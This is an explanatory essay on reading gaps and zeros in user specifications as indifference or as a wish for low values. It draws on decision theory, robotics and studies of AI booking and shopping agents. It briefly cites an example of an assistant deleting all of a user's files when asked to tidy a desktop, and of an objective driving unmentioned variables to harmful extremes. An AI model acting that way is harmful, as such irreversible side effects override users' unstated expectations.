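# Telling indifference from a wish to minimize in user specifications

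## The parts of a specification and what its gaps can mean

A user specification is whatever a person tells a system about the outcome they want. It can be a sentence, a form, a row of sliders or a set of examples. It is almost never complete, so a system that acts on it has to handle the gaps somehow. This is difficult because people leave the same gap for different reasons. Someone who does not care about noise and someone who wants as little noise as possible may both enter zero, or nothing.

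A user asks an AI assistant to book a hotel room for at most $200 a night. The booking form has a "nightlife nearby" slider that runs from 0 to 10 and is at 0. The user doesn't mention parking or cancellation terms. Only the price limit is reasonably clear, and even that leaves open whether the user would prefer a $150 room to a $190 room or find them equally acceptable.

### Attributes, levels, values and weights

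Decision analysis, which helps people choose by writing down what they want from the options, has terms for the parts of a specification. An attribute is one respect in which outcomes can differ. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes it as a measurement scale for how far an option achieves some objective. Price is an attribute, and so is nightlife if someone can measure it, say by counting the bars within 300 metres. A level is the amount or state of an attribute in a given outcome, such as $170, six bars or no parking.

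A value function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the user prefers. The additive form builds that number attribute by attribute:

V(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ is the level of the first attribute, v₁(x₁) is the score the user gives that level, and w₁ is the attribute's weight. The total is the sum of each attribute's weight times its score. Eisenführ, Weber and Langer (2010) call this the simplest and most important value function for several attributes. They restrict it to cases where the attributes meet certain independence conditions.

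*Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) uses a house purchase to explain a common convention, which scores the worst level on offer for each attribute as 0 and the best as 100. An attribute's weight then expresses how much moving from its worst level to its best is worth, compared with the same move on another attribute, so the weight depends on the range of levels on offer. "Is parking more important than price?" has no answer until one knows the range of prices. Morton calls such questions meaningless, although people answer them readily.

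The target is the level the user likes best, other things equal. For price, it is nearly always the lowest level. For nightlife, it depends on the person. Some want a street full of bars, some want none, and some want two or three good ones and would dislike twenty.

Suppose the assistant finds three hotels within the limit.

| Hotel | Price per night | Bars within 300 m | Parking | Cancellation |
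|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $150 | 15 | No | Non-refundable |
| Birch | $170 | 0 | No | Free |
| Cedar | $200 | 6 | Yes | Free |

Three users could submit the same form and still have different best options. If each dollar counts the same, the price scores are 100 for Alder, 60 for Birch and 0 for Cedar. The first user cares only about price, so price gets a weight of 1, everything else gets 0, and Alder wins. The second also wants as few bars as possible, and going from fifteen bars to none is worth half as much to them as saving $50. Price keeps its weight of 1 and nightlife gets 0.5, with nightlife scores of 0 for Alder, 100 for Birch and 60 for Cedar. The totals are 100, 110 and 30, so Birch wins. The third user comes by car, doesn't care about bars, and values a parking space one and a half times as much as saving $50. For this user, Cedar wins with 150, against 100 for Alder and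 60 for Birch.

The slider is ambiguous because "0" could be either a weight or a target in the formula. If it is a weight, the nightlife term drops out and the number of bars doesn't affect the total. If it is a target, having no bars scores best, and each additional bar lowers the total as long as the term's weight is above zero. The label "nightlife nearby" doesn't show which of these the designer built, let alone which the user had in mind.

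The user may also never have touched the slider. Researchers who collect data with sliders guard against this. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, a 2025 survey study of how people interpret the steps of a life-satisfaction scale, starts its sliders at random positions and asks anyone who tries to confirm without moving one whether they meant to. *Visual Decoding Operators* (2026), an experiment on how people read charts, uses a slider with no starting position, so participants must click on it before it holds a value. A hotel form whose slider starts at 0 records the same value whether the user chose zero or ignored the slider.

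### What a zero or a silence can mean

A zero or an omission in a specification can mean at least five things: the user is indifferent, wants a low value, has a preference but didn't state it, hasn't formed a preference yet, or has an expectation that seemed too obvious to mention.

Indifference is the simplest meaning a gap can have. The user is coming by train and doesn't care whether the hotel has parking. If the assistant takes the silence about parking for an oversight and insists on it to be safe, it books Cedar, and the user pays $50 a night more than necessary. If the user's zero for nightlife also meant "ignore this," an assistant that infers a wish for quiet rejects Alder and wastes $20 a night. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, warns against making too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants.

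A light sleeper can also leave the slider at zero. This user has a low target, meaning that they care about nightlife and would most like to have none. An assistant that treats the zero as indifference books Alder, which has fifteen bars close by, and counts the booking as a success because it found the cheapest room. This mistake can be systematic, because where rooms near bars are cheaper, as in the table, a search for low prices favors the rooms this user wanted to avoid.

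The user may have a preference about cancellation that they didn't state. Their meeting might move, so they want a refundable room, but they forgot to say so or ran out of patience with the form. They would tell the assistant if it asked. An assistant that assumes they are indifferent books the non-refundable rate. The price is under the limit, so the booking looks fine until the meeting moves and the user can't get a refund.

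*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily this sort of failure goes unnoticed. The researchers wrote full specifications for 48 computer tasks, then made variants in which the goal, the context or the constraints were vague or absent. Five language models, each paired with four software frameworks for running agents, produced 20,160 runs. When the goal was unclear, task completion fell by 57.2 percentage points, which a user would notice. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints the user was supposed to have in mind fell by 73.0 points. Leaving information out also lowered the success rate more than wording it vaguely did. The size of the drop in compliance is partly due to the design, since the evaluators held agents to rules that nobody had told them, in environments stocked with tools that broke those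 rules. The drop is therefore better evidence of how much stating a constraint accomplishes than of carelessness in the agents. But the user in the hotel example, like those evaluators, has a rule in mind that the request doesn't mention.

The user may also not have formed a preference yet. Suppose they have only ever booked refundable rooms and don't know that hotels sell any other kind. When asked whether cancellation terms matter, they honestly answer "not really". But when they see Alder's non-refundable rate beside Birch's, which costs $20 more and includes free cancellation, they discover that they would gladly pay the difference. The assistant would be wrong to treat their first answer as indifference.

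*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) looked for such cases among 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, ask to see examples, or ask for an explanation. All of them needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. They could then state a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples and 75% after asking for an explanation. The study is small, and it counted any written preference as a success, so participants may have made up some answers just to have something to write. Still, it shows that people who can't state a preference often aren't indifferent.

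Systems handle this case badly. Saracay and colleagues also built simulated shoppers whose preferences develop only when the agent supplies the right question, example or explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the right item 94.3% of the time when it was given the full preferences at the start. After five turns of conversation, the model and a simulated shopper together chose correctly 27.6% of the time. Part of the drop occurs because the shopper may not recognise the right item even when the agent recommends it.

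*AcCoRD* (2026), a test of shopping and travel agents, separates preferences that a simulated user holds back until the agent asks from preferences that arise only when the agent mentions a particular feature, such as a meal on a flight. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested, scored 0.80 for satisfying held-back shopping preferences and 0.23 for satisfying newly arising ones. For travel bookings, the scores were 0.88 and 0.65. Newer models may well do better, but the gap arises because a general question cannot bring out a preference that the user does not have yet, and because the simulated users are designed to deflect such questions.

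Finally, some expectations are too obvious to state. The user expects a private room with a door that locks, in a hotel that is open on their dates. An assistant that finds a bunk in an eight-bed dormitory for $40 has respected the price limit and contradicted nothing the user wrote. Anthropic's document calls such expectations "background desiderata", standards that a user might not mention even when asked to spell out their goals. Its example is a programmer who takes for granted that the model will not switch to another programming language halfway through. Asking "Anything else that matters to you?" may well bring up the forgotten refund, because the user may mention a meeting that could move, but hardly anyone would reply that the door should lock.

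Morton advises choosing criteria that distinguish between the options, which helps explain why people leave these things out. An attribute that all the options share stays off the list, however much it matters. Every ordinary hotel room has a lock, so a user doesn't need to mention locks. The omission becomes dangerous when the assistant searches more widely than the user imagined and finds options that differ on that attribute. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's equivalent document, gives a starker example in which a user asks an assistant to clean up their desktop and it deletes all the files.

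### Where the problem arose

The vocabulary above is roughly half a century old. In *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives* (1969), the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described ways to assess alternatives by their performance on several attributes. By 1975 he and Ralph Keeney were circulating the manuscript of a book on the subject, *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*. In his survey of the same year, Keeney wrote that the theory had only recently been developed, and that the weakest part of applying it was putting numbers on the decision maker's preferences.

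Those methods assume an analyst who works through the list with the person. Morton asks that the list be complete, so that it captures everything the people involved care about, but also notes that people are often unsure of their own objectives, even in decisions that are quite important to them. Gaps were therefore a familiar defect, but someone had a chance to catch them because a person looked at the result before anyone acted on it.

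AI safety researchers have asked what a machine does with an incomplete objective when it acts on its own. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that if a system optimizes a function of many variables and the objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and the result may be highly undesirable if a person cares about one of those. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard illustration, a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and so knocks over a vase in its path. An objective that covers one aspect of the environment, the paper says, "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". In the additive formula, a missing attribute has, in effect, a weight of zero. The system therefore treats every gap as indifference,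 whatever the user meant by it, and will give up any amount of the missing attribute for the slightest gain on one that counts.

Assistants built on language models behave less uniformly, because each model has its own preferences. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it expects its models to fill in the details of incomplete instructions when they act as agents, while keeping their effects on the world under control. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) shows how differently models fill in those details. Kireyev gave 28 models thousands of choices between real New York hotels, described by ten attributes including price, review score and free cancellation, and estimated from each model's bookings how heavily it weighed each attribute. Five models mostly took whichever hotel came first in the list. The others differed widely in how they traded price against quality, and on identical tasks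 the average booking ranged from $247 a night with GPT-5.4 to $393 with Phi-4 Mini.

Models in the same product family also differ. At a nightly rate of $250, GPT-5.4 chose as if one extra point of review score were worth $107. The figure was $222 for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for Nano, the smallest version. The dollar amounts depend on how the prompt presents the hotels, but the models stayed in the same order when Kireyev changed the format. A user who says nothing about quality may therefore get a different hotel from the same request after switching to a cheaper version of the same assistant.

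## Indifference and a low target defined

The indifferent user and the light sleeper both left the nightlife slider at 0. If an assistant showed them two hotels that differed only in the number of bars nearby, the indifferent user would find them equally good, while the light sleeper would choose the one with fewer bars. Comparisons like this are enough to define both states exactly.

### Changing one attribute at a time

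Write an outcome as (a, r), where a is the level of attribute i and r, for "rest", stands for the levels of all the other attributes. A user is indifferent to attribute i if, for every pair of levels a and b and for every r,

(a, r) is exactly as good as (b, r).

The definition is demanding because it covers all levels and all values of r. A user who finds six bars as good as none near a $170 hotel might still object to fifteen bars, or to six when the windows are thin. One strict preference between outcomes that differ only in nightlife refutes indifference, while many ties only make it more plausible. A guest who cares about parking only when they bring a car is conditionally indifferent, so they don't meet the requirement "for every r".

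A user has a low target for attribute i if there is a level t, at or near the bottom of the range, such that moving down towards t always improves the outcome when nothing else changes. In symbols, whenever a > b ≥ t, and for every r,

(b, r) is better than (a, r).

Under these definitions, no one can be indifferent to an attribute and also have a low target for it, provided the attribute has at least two levels at or above t. Many people satisfy neither definition, such as a user who would like two or three good bars within walking distance. An assistant that learns that nightlife matters to someone can therefore rule out indifference, but it still doesn't know whether they want more or less of it.

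The definition of a low target leaves open how a user ranks levels below t, which matters when levels can be negative. Suppose a user books an airport shuttle and the system records its arrival in minutes after the agreed time, so that −20 means twenty minutes early. A user who wants this number as low as possible prefers −20 to 0, while one who wants it as near zero as possible prefers 0 and may dislike −20 as much as 20. Either user could type "0" into a box marked "delay". The two wishes produce the same ranking for bars, since a street can't have a negative number of them.

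It isn't always obvious that a scale extends below zero. Zero decibels is roughly the faintest sound that a person with good hearing can detect, and some rooms are quiet enough to measure below it. Software often rescales attributes so that the average is zero. A system that aims for zero on such a scale finds a hotel with an average number of bars, which suits neither the light sleeper nor the user who doesn't care.

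### Why one number is not enough

A simple formula keeps the two ideas apart by giving each attribute both a weight w and a target t:

L(x) = w₁(x₁ − t₁)² + w₂(x₂ − t₂)² + … + wₙ(xₙ − tₙ)²

L is a loss, so lower is better. It is an additive value function with the sign reversed, in which each level's score depends on its squared distance from the target. Squaring is used for convenience, and it makes misses of the same size above and below the target count equally. A target of 0 therefore means "as near zero as possible". To express "as low as possible", the target has to be at or below the lowest level that can occur.

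If wᵢ = 0, the term wᵢ(xᵢ − tᵢ)² is 0 for every value of tᵢ. Targets of 0, 5 and 1,000 all produce the same losses and the same ranking of hotels. An indifferent user therefore has no target, so the assistant can't infer one from their choices.

A form with one slider per attribute lets users set either a weight or a target, and the designer has to choose the other. If the slider sets the weight, the designer's target is usually "as much as possible". If it sets the target, every position stands for a level, so users have no way to say that the attribute doesn't matter. Some dialogue systems solve this by adding a separate "don't care" value.

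The choice can change which hotel ranks first. On scales from 0 to 1, Hotel A scores 0.9 for comfort and 0.6 for nightlife, and Hotel B scores 0.7 and 0. The user's comfort target is 1, with a weight of 1, and the nightlife slider is at 0.

| Meaning of the 0 | Loss for A | Loss for B | Better hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.3² = 0.09 | A |
| Target of 0, weight of 1 | 0.1² + 0.6² = 0.37 | 0.3² + 0² = 0.09 | B |

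Even when the 0 is clearly a target, an assistant also needs its weight to choose between the hotels. With a nightlife weight of w, hotel A's loss is 0.01 + 0.36w, and hotel B's stays at 0.09. B has the lower loss only if w is above about 0.22. A user who prefers a quiet street but cares about quiet a tenth as much as comfort should still get A.

The ambiguity is also easy to miss in testing. Suppose a designer moves the slider to the middle. If the slider sets the weight to 0.5, with a target of 1, the losses are 0.09 for A and 0.59 for B. If it sets the target to 0.5, with a weight of 1, the losses are 0.02 and 0.34. Both designs recommend A. For these two hotels, the recommendations differ only when the slider is below about 0.23.

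### Goal states and goal distributions

Robot designers face the same problem when they specify a goal as a state of the world. A full state contains a value for everything the robot tracks. If the task is to put a red block in a box, the goal state also gives positions for the other blocks on the table, and the robot will try to match those too. Designers often avoided this by removing variables from the goal by hand, which takes insight into each task and is very hard when the state is a camera image.

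Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *DisCo RL*, gave the robot a probability distribution over goal states instead. The robot earns more reward the more probable its current state is under that distribution. For the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, leaving out constants, the reward in state s is

r(s) = −½ (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

The vector μ is the mean of the distribution, and the matrix Σ describes how widely it spreads in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. If the dimensions vary independently, this is the loss from the hotel example with its sign reversed. The target for dimension i is μᵢ, and its weight is 1/(2σᵢ²), where σᵢ² is the variance. A standard deviation of 0.1 gives a weight of 50, and one of 10 gives a weight of 0.005. A wide spread therefore marks a dimension as unimportant without deleting it.

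A single goal state is the extreme case of a distribution with no spread. Indifference is the opposite extreme, a distribution that is uniform along the dimension in question. A Gaussian with finite variance is never uniform, so even a wide one expresses a very weak preference. When Nasiriany and colleagues estimated a distribution from examples, they replaced every entry of Σ⁻¹ smaller than 0.25 in absolute value with 0. This keeps chance patterns in a few dozen examples from being treated as goals, but it also erases any real preference below the cutoff.

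In simulation, the method used 30 to 50 examples of success for each task to train policies that generally ended up about as close to the goal as policies trained on the true reward. One task required a robot arm to move a red object into a box and ignore three other objects. The matrix can also link dimensions, so that the target for one depends on the level of another. A robot packing a box needs this because the items should end up in the box wherever the box is.

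A wide distribution can also represent a robot's uncertainty about its goal, as it does in *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* (Conkey and Hermans, 2020). In one of the paper's experiments, a robot has to intercept a moving target whose position it can only estimate. The target has a definite position and the robot has to reach it, so a wide spread is a reason to look again. When the spread marks a dimension that doesn't matter, looking again would waste time. A distribution can thus separate weights from targets without distinguishing indifference from ignorance. A hotel assistant would lose that distinction if it stored "the user hasn't told me about cancellation" in the same way as "the user doesn't care about cancellation".

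Some machine-learning systems define reward as a weighted sum of features instead of using targets. A positive weight rewards more of a feature, a negative weight rewards less of it, and a zero weight means indifference. Zero is therefore no longer ambiguous, but users can't ask for two or three bars unless someone adds a feature such as "distance from the ideal number of bars".

### Controls for text models

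Developers of language models have built similar controls for the style of a reply. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses scores from 0 to 9 for seven attributes: quality, helpfulness, creativity, humor, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness. One model first learns to predict these scores for existing replies, and a second then learns to write a reply from a prompt and a list of scores. Because the scores describe levels, the numbers a user enters are targets.

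None of the ten values means "any level will do". To compare their model with others, Dong and colleagues set quality and helpfulness to 9 and everything else to 0. That makes sense for toxicity and violence, which hardly anyone wants in an ordinary answer. But it also means requesting replies with no humor or creativity, which is different from having no preference about them.

The difference shows up when someone asks the model for a joke. It told one with humor at 9, but at 6 or lower it replied that it didn't know any jokes. The researchers suggest that this could help a chatbot that has to stay formal. But if a user left humor at 0 because they had no view on it, the setting would override their request. This is a single prompt, so it shows that the conflict can happen but not how often.

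The original method also doesn't strictly enforce the requested scores. On 100 prompts chosen to provoke bad answers, raising the toxicity setting from 0 to 9 increased an automatic toxicity rating only from 0.063 to 0.104. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes a revised method, SteerLM 2.0, which samples several replies to a prompt and trains the model towards those that better reflect the requested scores. This helps users who mean the numbers as targets, but it makes things worse for users whose zero for humor meant "I don't mind", because the model now avoids humor more reliably.

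A developer can instead condition a model on weights. The training reward is then a weighted sum of attribute scores, and the model receives the weights as part of its input. With a weight of 0, humor has no effect on the reward, so how funny the replies are depends on the other attributes. This suits a user who is indifferent to humor, but a user who wants no jokes needs a negative weight or a separate attribute such as seriousness.

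A recent design has separate codes for "none of this" and "nothing said about this". In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, that reads a list of features alongside the text. The list draws on 844 units, each a group of related features that the researchers extracted from the internal activity of another language model. For each stretch of text, a unit is marked +1 (present), −1 (absent) or 0 (left out of the list). If a unit stood for humor, −1 would be the low target and 0 would leave humor unspecified.

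In this system, leaving a feature unspecified is still not the same as being indifferent to it. As it writes, Mancelle-3B predicts which features the next stretch of text is likely to have. It then adds the most likely ones to its own list as present, and often some of the least likely as absent, and blends the user's settings with these predictions. If the user doesn't specify humor, the model may therefore fill in whatever is typical of such a text. That is harmless if the user doesn't care, but it is a guess if they have an unstated preference.

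Castillo and colleagues also trained a different model of similar size to follow a SteerLM-style list of units with levels, and it steered less strongly than Mancelle-3B. The two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show how much the three-valued signal contributes.

### States that look like indifference

A user can say "no preference" between two hotels without being indifferent to the attribute that distinguishes them. They may already have enough of what they want, their preference may be very weak, or they may be unable to compare the two.

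Satiation means that further improvement stops mattering beyond some threshold. A light sleeper might find zero, one and two bars equally acceptable and object to each bar after that. In the formula, max(0, x − 2)² would replace (x − t)², so the loss stays at 0 up to two bars and then rises. If every hotel on the list has two bars or fewer, this user behaves exactly like someone who doesn't care. The assistant can tell the two users apart only by asking about a noisier street. Robot goals often have this form too. Conkey and Hermans describe goals that accept all states within a region equally, such as an object anywhere on one part of a table.

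A very weak preference has a small but nonzero effect on the loss. It decides the choice whenever the options tie on everything else, and its effect can grow large if the attribute varies over a wide range. The strength of a preference depends on how much the loss changes across the available levels, which depends on the target as well as the weight. If the levels are 0 and 1, a weight of 1 and a target of 0 give losses of 0 and 1. A weight of 0.01 and a target of −50 give losses of 25 and 26.01, so the gap is slightly larger even though the weight is a hundred times smaller.

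People may also fail to notice small differences. In *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) use a model that goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce, in which a person prefers one option to another only if the gap in value exceeds a threshold. Suppose a light sleeper notices differences in noise only above 3 decibels. They can't tell a 30-decibel room from a 32-decibel room, or a 32-decibel room from a 34-decibel room, but they prefer 30 to 34. An assistant that treated each tie as indifference could move them to a noisier room in steps too small to notice. The model avoids this error because it defines a person as indifferent between two options only if they also can't distinguish them by comparing each with other options. The 30- and 32-decibel rooms fail that condition because the sleeper can tell the 30-decibel room, but not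 the 32-decibel room, from the 34-decibel room.

Incomparability is a different kind of tie. Two options are incomparable for a user if neither is better and they aren't equally good. A traveler torn between a lively hotel in the old town and a silent one by the sea may be in this position. As *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out, incomparability is a relation between options, not between the objectives behind them. A shopper can still have a clear preference between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. Likewise, a traveler who can't compare those two hotels may easily choose between two others that also differ in quiet and excitement.

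No loss formula can represent this state. The formula gives every hotel a number, so for any two hotels, either one number is lower or the two are equal. A system using such a formula must record the torn traveler as either having a preference or being indifferent. If it records indifference, it may let a one-dollar price difference settle a choice the traveler found hard.

### Breaking a tie with a small bonus

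The small-improvement test distinguishes indifference from incomparability. When a user has no preference between two options, the test is to improve one slightly and ask again. If the user was indifferent, they should now prefer the improved option, because the original version was exactly as good as the alternative. If they still can't choose, the options were incomparable.

Suppose two rooms differ only in that one is on a lively street and the other on a quiet one. The assistant asks which room the user would choose if the first were $1 cheaper, and then, separately, if the second were $1 cheaper. Asking both questions helps because a single discount can hide a weak preference.

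| The user's actual state | Choice with $1 off the lively room | Choice with $1 off the quiet room |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent between the two | Lively | Quiet |
| Prefers quiet, by less than $1 | Lively | Quiet |
| Prefers quiet, by more than $1 | Quiet | Quiet |
| Finds the two incomparable | Still can't choose | Still can't choose |

The first two rows match, so the test can't prove exact indifference. It can show that any preference between these two rooms is worth less than a dollar, which is usually all a booking assistant needs to know. A satiated user would also answer as in the first row, so the assistant would have to repeat the test with a livelier street to distinguish satiation from indifference.

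The bonus has to be just large enough for the user to notice and care about. A $100 discount would settle the question for many people who were torn, so they would look indifferent. A one-cent discount might be too small for anyone to care about, which would make an indifferent user look torn.

Economists have asked whether an observer could draw the same distinction from choices alone. They had commonly assumed that the preferences a person's choices reveal must be complete, meaning that the person can rank any two options or call them equal. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argued that this assumption is unnecessary and that choices can reveal whether a person is indifferent or indecisive. As Ok and Tserenjigmid restate the test, a person is indifferent between two options if they strictly prefer neither and rank both the same way against every third option.

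The example with three options also applies to hotels. A traveler chooses the lively hotel over the quiet hotel about half the time, and still does so when the quiet hotel is $5 cheaper. Between the quiet hotel at full price and the same hotel at $5 less, they always take the cheaper offer. If the even splits came from indifference, the lively hotel would be exactly as good as each of the two quiet offers, and those would then be exactly as good as each other. Since the traveler always takes the cheaper one, they must instead be undecided between lively and quiet. The $5 discount serves the same purpose as the small bonus, and no one has to ask the traveler how they feel.

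The method needs that third option. If an assistant has only seen someone choose between two hotels, the condition about third options is satisfied automatically, and a torn person counts as indifferent. The method also needs repeated choices from a person whose preferences stay the same. Ok and Tserenjigmid caution that passing the test doesn't prove indifference caused the choices. Someone who picks one hotel 99 times out of 100 can pass, because the test checks only whether they ever choose the other. A clear preference and one mistake would be a more natural explanation. People also sometimes try an option they like less out of curiosity.

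When the assistant can talk to the user, it can offer "equally good" and "I can't decide" as separate answers. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that people experience these states and can report them. Its evidence comes from interviews and from earlier studies in which participants volunteered that they were undecided or conflicted. If a question forces a choice, a coin flip between equals, a painful compromise and a firm preference all produce the same answer. Reports of indifference show where a system has room to choose, and reports of conflict show which trade-offs people find morally difficult.

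## When indifference to one attribute depends on another

The third user in the hotel example came by car and valued a parking space at $75. Suppose the same person plans to take the train next month. Parking is then worth nothing to them, so when the assistant asks, they truthfully answer "I don't care about parking". This is true only if they travel by train, but they have no reason to say so. If the assistant then finds a hire car that costs less than the train ticket, and books it along with the cheapest hotel, the user will have nowhere to park.

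### Preferences that do not depend on the rest

Decision analysts describe this kind of dependence with the concept of preferential independence. Divide the attributes into two groups, X and Y. X is preferentially independent of Y if the user ranks the levels of X in the same order whatever the fixed levels of Y. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, define this as a condition on all levels x₁ and x₂ of X and all levels y₁ and y₂ of Y:

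(x₁, y₁) is at least as good as (x₂, y₁) exactly when (x₁, y₂) is at least as good as (x₂, y₂).

Let X be parking and Y the means of travel. A guest who comes by train is indifferent to parking, so a hotel without it is at least as good as one with it. If the same guest comes by car, the hotel without parking is worse. The condition therefore fails, even though this guest never prefers a hotel without parking.

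Attributes are mutually preferentially independent if every group of them is preferentially independent of all the others. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2003), in *Conjoint measurement tools for MCDM*, distinguish this from weak independence, which covers only single attributes. Suppose a traveler always prefers a lower price, a shorter distance to the station and a hotel with a shuttle bus. Weak independence holds because these preferences never change direction. But the traveler would pay $20 to be a kilometre closer if there is no shuttle, and only $5 if there is one. If a hotel one kilometre closer costs $10 more, the traveler prefers it when neither hotel has a shuttle, but prefers the farther hotel when both do. Price and distance as a pair are therefore not preferentially independent of the shuttle. An assistant that asks only whether more or less of each attribute is better would miss this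 dependence.

In *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, Smith and Dyer (2021) recommend asking directly whether trade-offs between two attributes depend on the levels of the others.

### A ranking that flips rules out indifference

If a user is completely indifferent to an attribute, their preferences over everything else cannot depend on it. The proof takes three steps. Suppose the user is indifferent to attribute i. Let a and b be two of its levels, and let r and s be two combinations of levels for all the other attributes. Suppose also that the user finds r at least as good as s when attribute i is at a. Then:

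1. (b, r) is exactly as good as (a, r), by indifference.
2. (a, r) is at least as good as (a, s), by assumption.
3. (a, s) is exactly as good as (b, s), by indifference.

By transitivity, (b, r) is at least as good as (b, s). The levels a and b were arbitrary, so the user ranks r and s the same way at every level of attribute i.

The proof gives a test for ruling out indifference. If changing an attribute alters how the user ranks the others, the user is not indifferent to it. Suppose a guest would hire a car if the hotel has parking and take the train if it doesn't. If they were indifferent to parking, driving would be equally good with or without it, and so would taking the train. Driving to a hotel with parking would then be better than taking the train to either hotel, which would be better than driving to the hotel without parking. Since driving would be equally good in both cases, driving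 to the hotel with parking would have to be better than itself. *CP-nets* derives the same contradiction for two abstract attributes.

An assistant can therefore discover that parking matters by asking only about transport, even after the guest has said that parking doesn't matter. But the reversal doesn't show whether parking matters when the guest drives, when they take the train, or in both cases. To find out, the assistant has to fix the means of travel and compare two hotels that differ only in parking.

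A user who passes the test may still care about the attribute. For example, someone may prefer fewer bars at every price and still care a great deal about price. The proof also assumes that ties are transitive, which isn't true for the light sleeper who can't hear differences below 3 decibels. It also fails for someone who says "no preference" because they can't compare the options. A reversal is stronger evidence when the user finds the options clearly different than when they find them nearly equal.

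### When separate scores can be added

Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, is the original source of the theorem on when an additive value function exists, which Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook also covers. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, proves a more general version. It assumes that the levels of each attribute form a continuum, as prices and distances roughly do, and that at least three attributes matter to the user. Then a continuous additive value function represents the user's preferences exactly when three conditions hold:

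- The user can rank any two outcomes or call them equal, and the rankings are transitive.
- Preferences are continuous, so a strict preference survives a small enough change in the levels.
- The attributes are mutually preferentially independent.

Wakker calls an attribute "inessential" if the user is completely indifferent to it. Inessential attributes don't count towards the three, and dropping them doesn't change the ranking. A form with ten sliders may therefore contain only two attributes that matter to a particular user.

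With only two attributes, mutual independence requires only that the user rank the levels of each attribute in the same order whatever the level of the other, so the theorem needs a further requirement, the Thomsen condition. For levels a, b and c of one attribute and s, t and v of the other, if (a, t) is as good as (b, s), and (b, v) is as good as (c, t), then (a, v) must be as good as (c, s). Any additive function satisfies this condition, because adding the first two equations and cancelling the shared terms gives the third.

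The continuum matters too, since a booking site offers only a few hotels. Bouyssou and Pirlot give an example with three levels on each of two attributes, which here become price and distance from the centre. A traveler ranks nine hotels from best to worst:

| Rank | Price | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150 | 1 km |
| 2 | $170 | 1 km |
| 3 | $150 | 2 km |
| 4 | $150 | 3 km |
| 5 | $170 | 2 km |
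| 6 | $190 | 1 km |
| 7 | $190 | 2 km |
| 8 | $170 | 3 km |
| 9 | $190 | 3 km |

At every distance the traveler prefers the cheaper hotel, and at every price the closer one, so independence holds. But no additive scores fit the ranking. The fourth hotel ranks above the sixth, so the scores for $150 and 3 km must add up to more than those for $190 and 1 km. The second also ranks above the third, and the seventh above the eighth. Adding the inequalities from these last two comparisons and cancelling the scores for $170 and 2 km gives the opposite inequality.

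Without independence, no additive function can work, however many levels there are. When two outcomes share a level of some attribute, that attribute adds the same amount to both totals, so it can't affect which is higher. Take two hotels that differ only in price and parking, one like Alder at $150 without parking and one like Cedar at $200 with it. The guest who values parking at $75 when driving should get the $200 hotel if they drive and the $150 hotel if they take the train. An assistant that gives parking a fixed value recommends the same hotel for both trips, the $200 one if the value is above $50 and the $150 one if it is below. Learning from more of this guest's bookings wouldn't help, because no single value is right for both trips.

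Some attributes interact and still allow an additive formula. Smith and Dyer use the example of a person who values a life by multiplying its quality by the square root of its length and by a function of yearly consumption. If every factor is above zero, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing the ranking. But Morton points out that extending a life by zero years has no value, however good the person's health would be, so at that length quality makes no difference. Likewise, the value of parking is multiplied by one if the guest has a car and by zero if they don't. For a guest without a car, the product is zero with or without parking, so no rescaling can recover a preference between the two.

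Even where logarithms work, an assistant that asks about one attribute at a time can end up with the wrong formula. In Smith and Dyer's example, quality runs from 0.2 to 1, and the person would naturally put the halfway point at 0.6, but the correct midpoint for the additive formula is about 0.45. They differ because better health is worth more to this person the longer they live. Smith and Dyer therefore recommend also checking whether the value of improving one attribute depends on the levels of the others.

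### Goals as preferences with other things equal

People rarely state a full ranking. They say "I'd like free cancellation", which can't mean that they prefer any refundable hotel to any non-refundable one. Boutilier and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table was better than a square one, meaning a square one of similar height, wood and price. Philosophers call this a *ceteris paribus* preference, from the Latin for "other things being equal".

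*Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) uses this idea to define goals for planning software. A condition is a goal if achieving it never makes an outcome worse when everything else stays the same. It is a strict goal if it also makes at least one outcome better. A goal can therefore be irrelevant in some circumstances, but it is never something to avoid. This is looser than preferential independence, which doesn't allow a preference to become a tie. "The hotel has parking" is a strict goal for a guest who sometimes drives, although it makes no difference when they take the train. A nightclub next door is not a goal for someone who wants it on a weekend trip but dreads it before a morning meeting.

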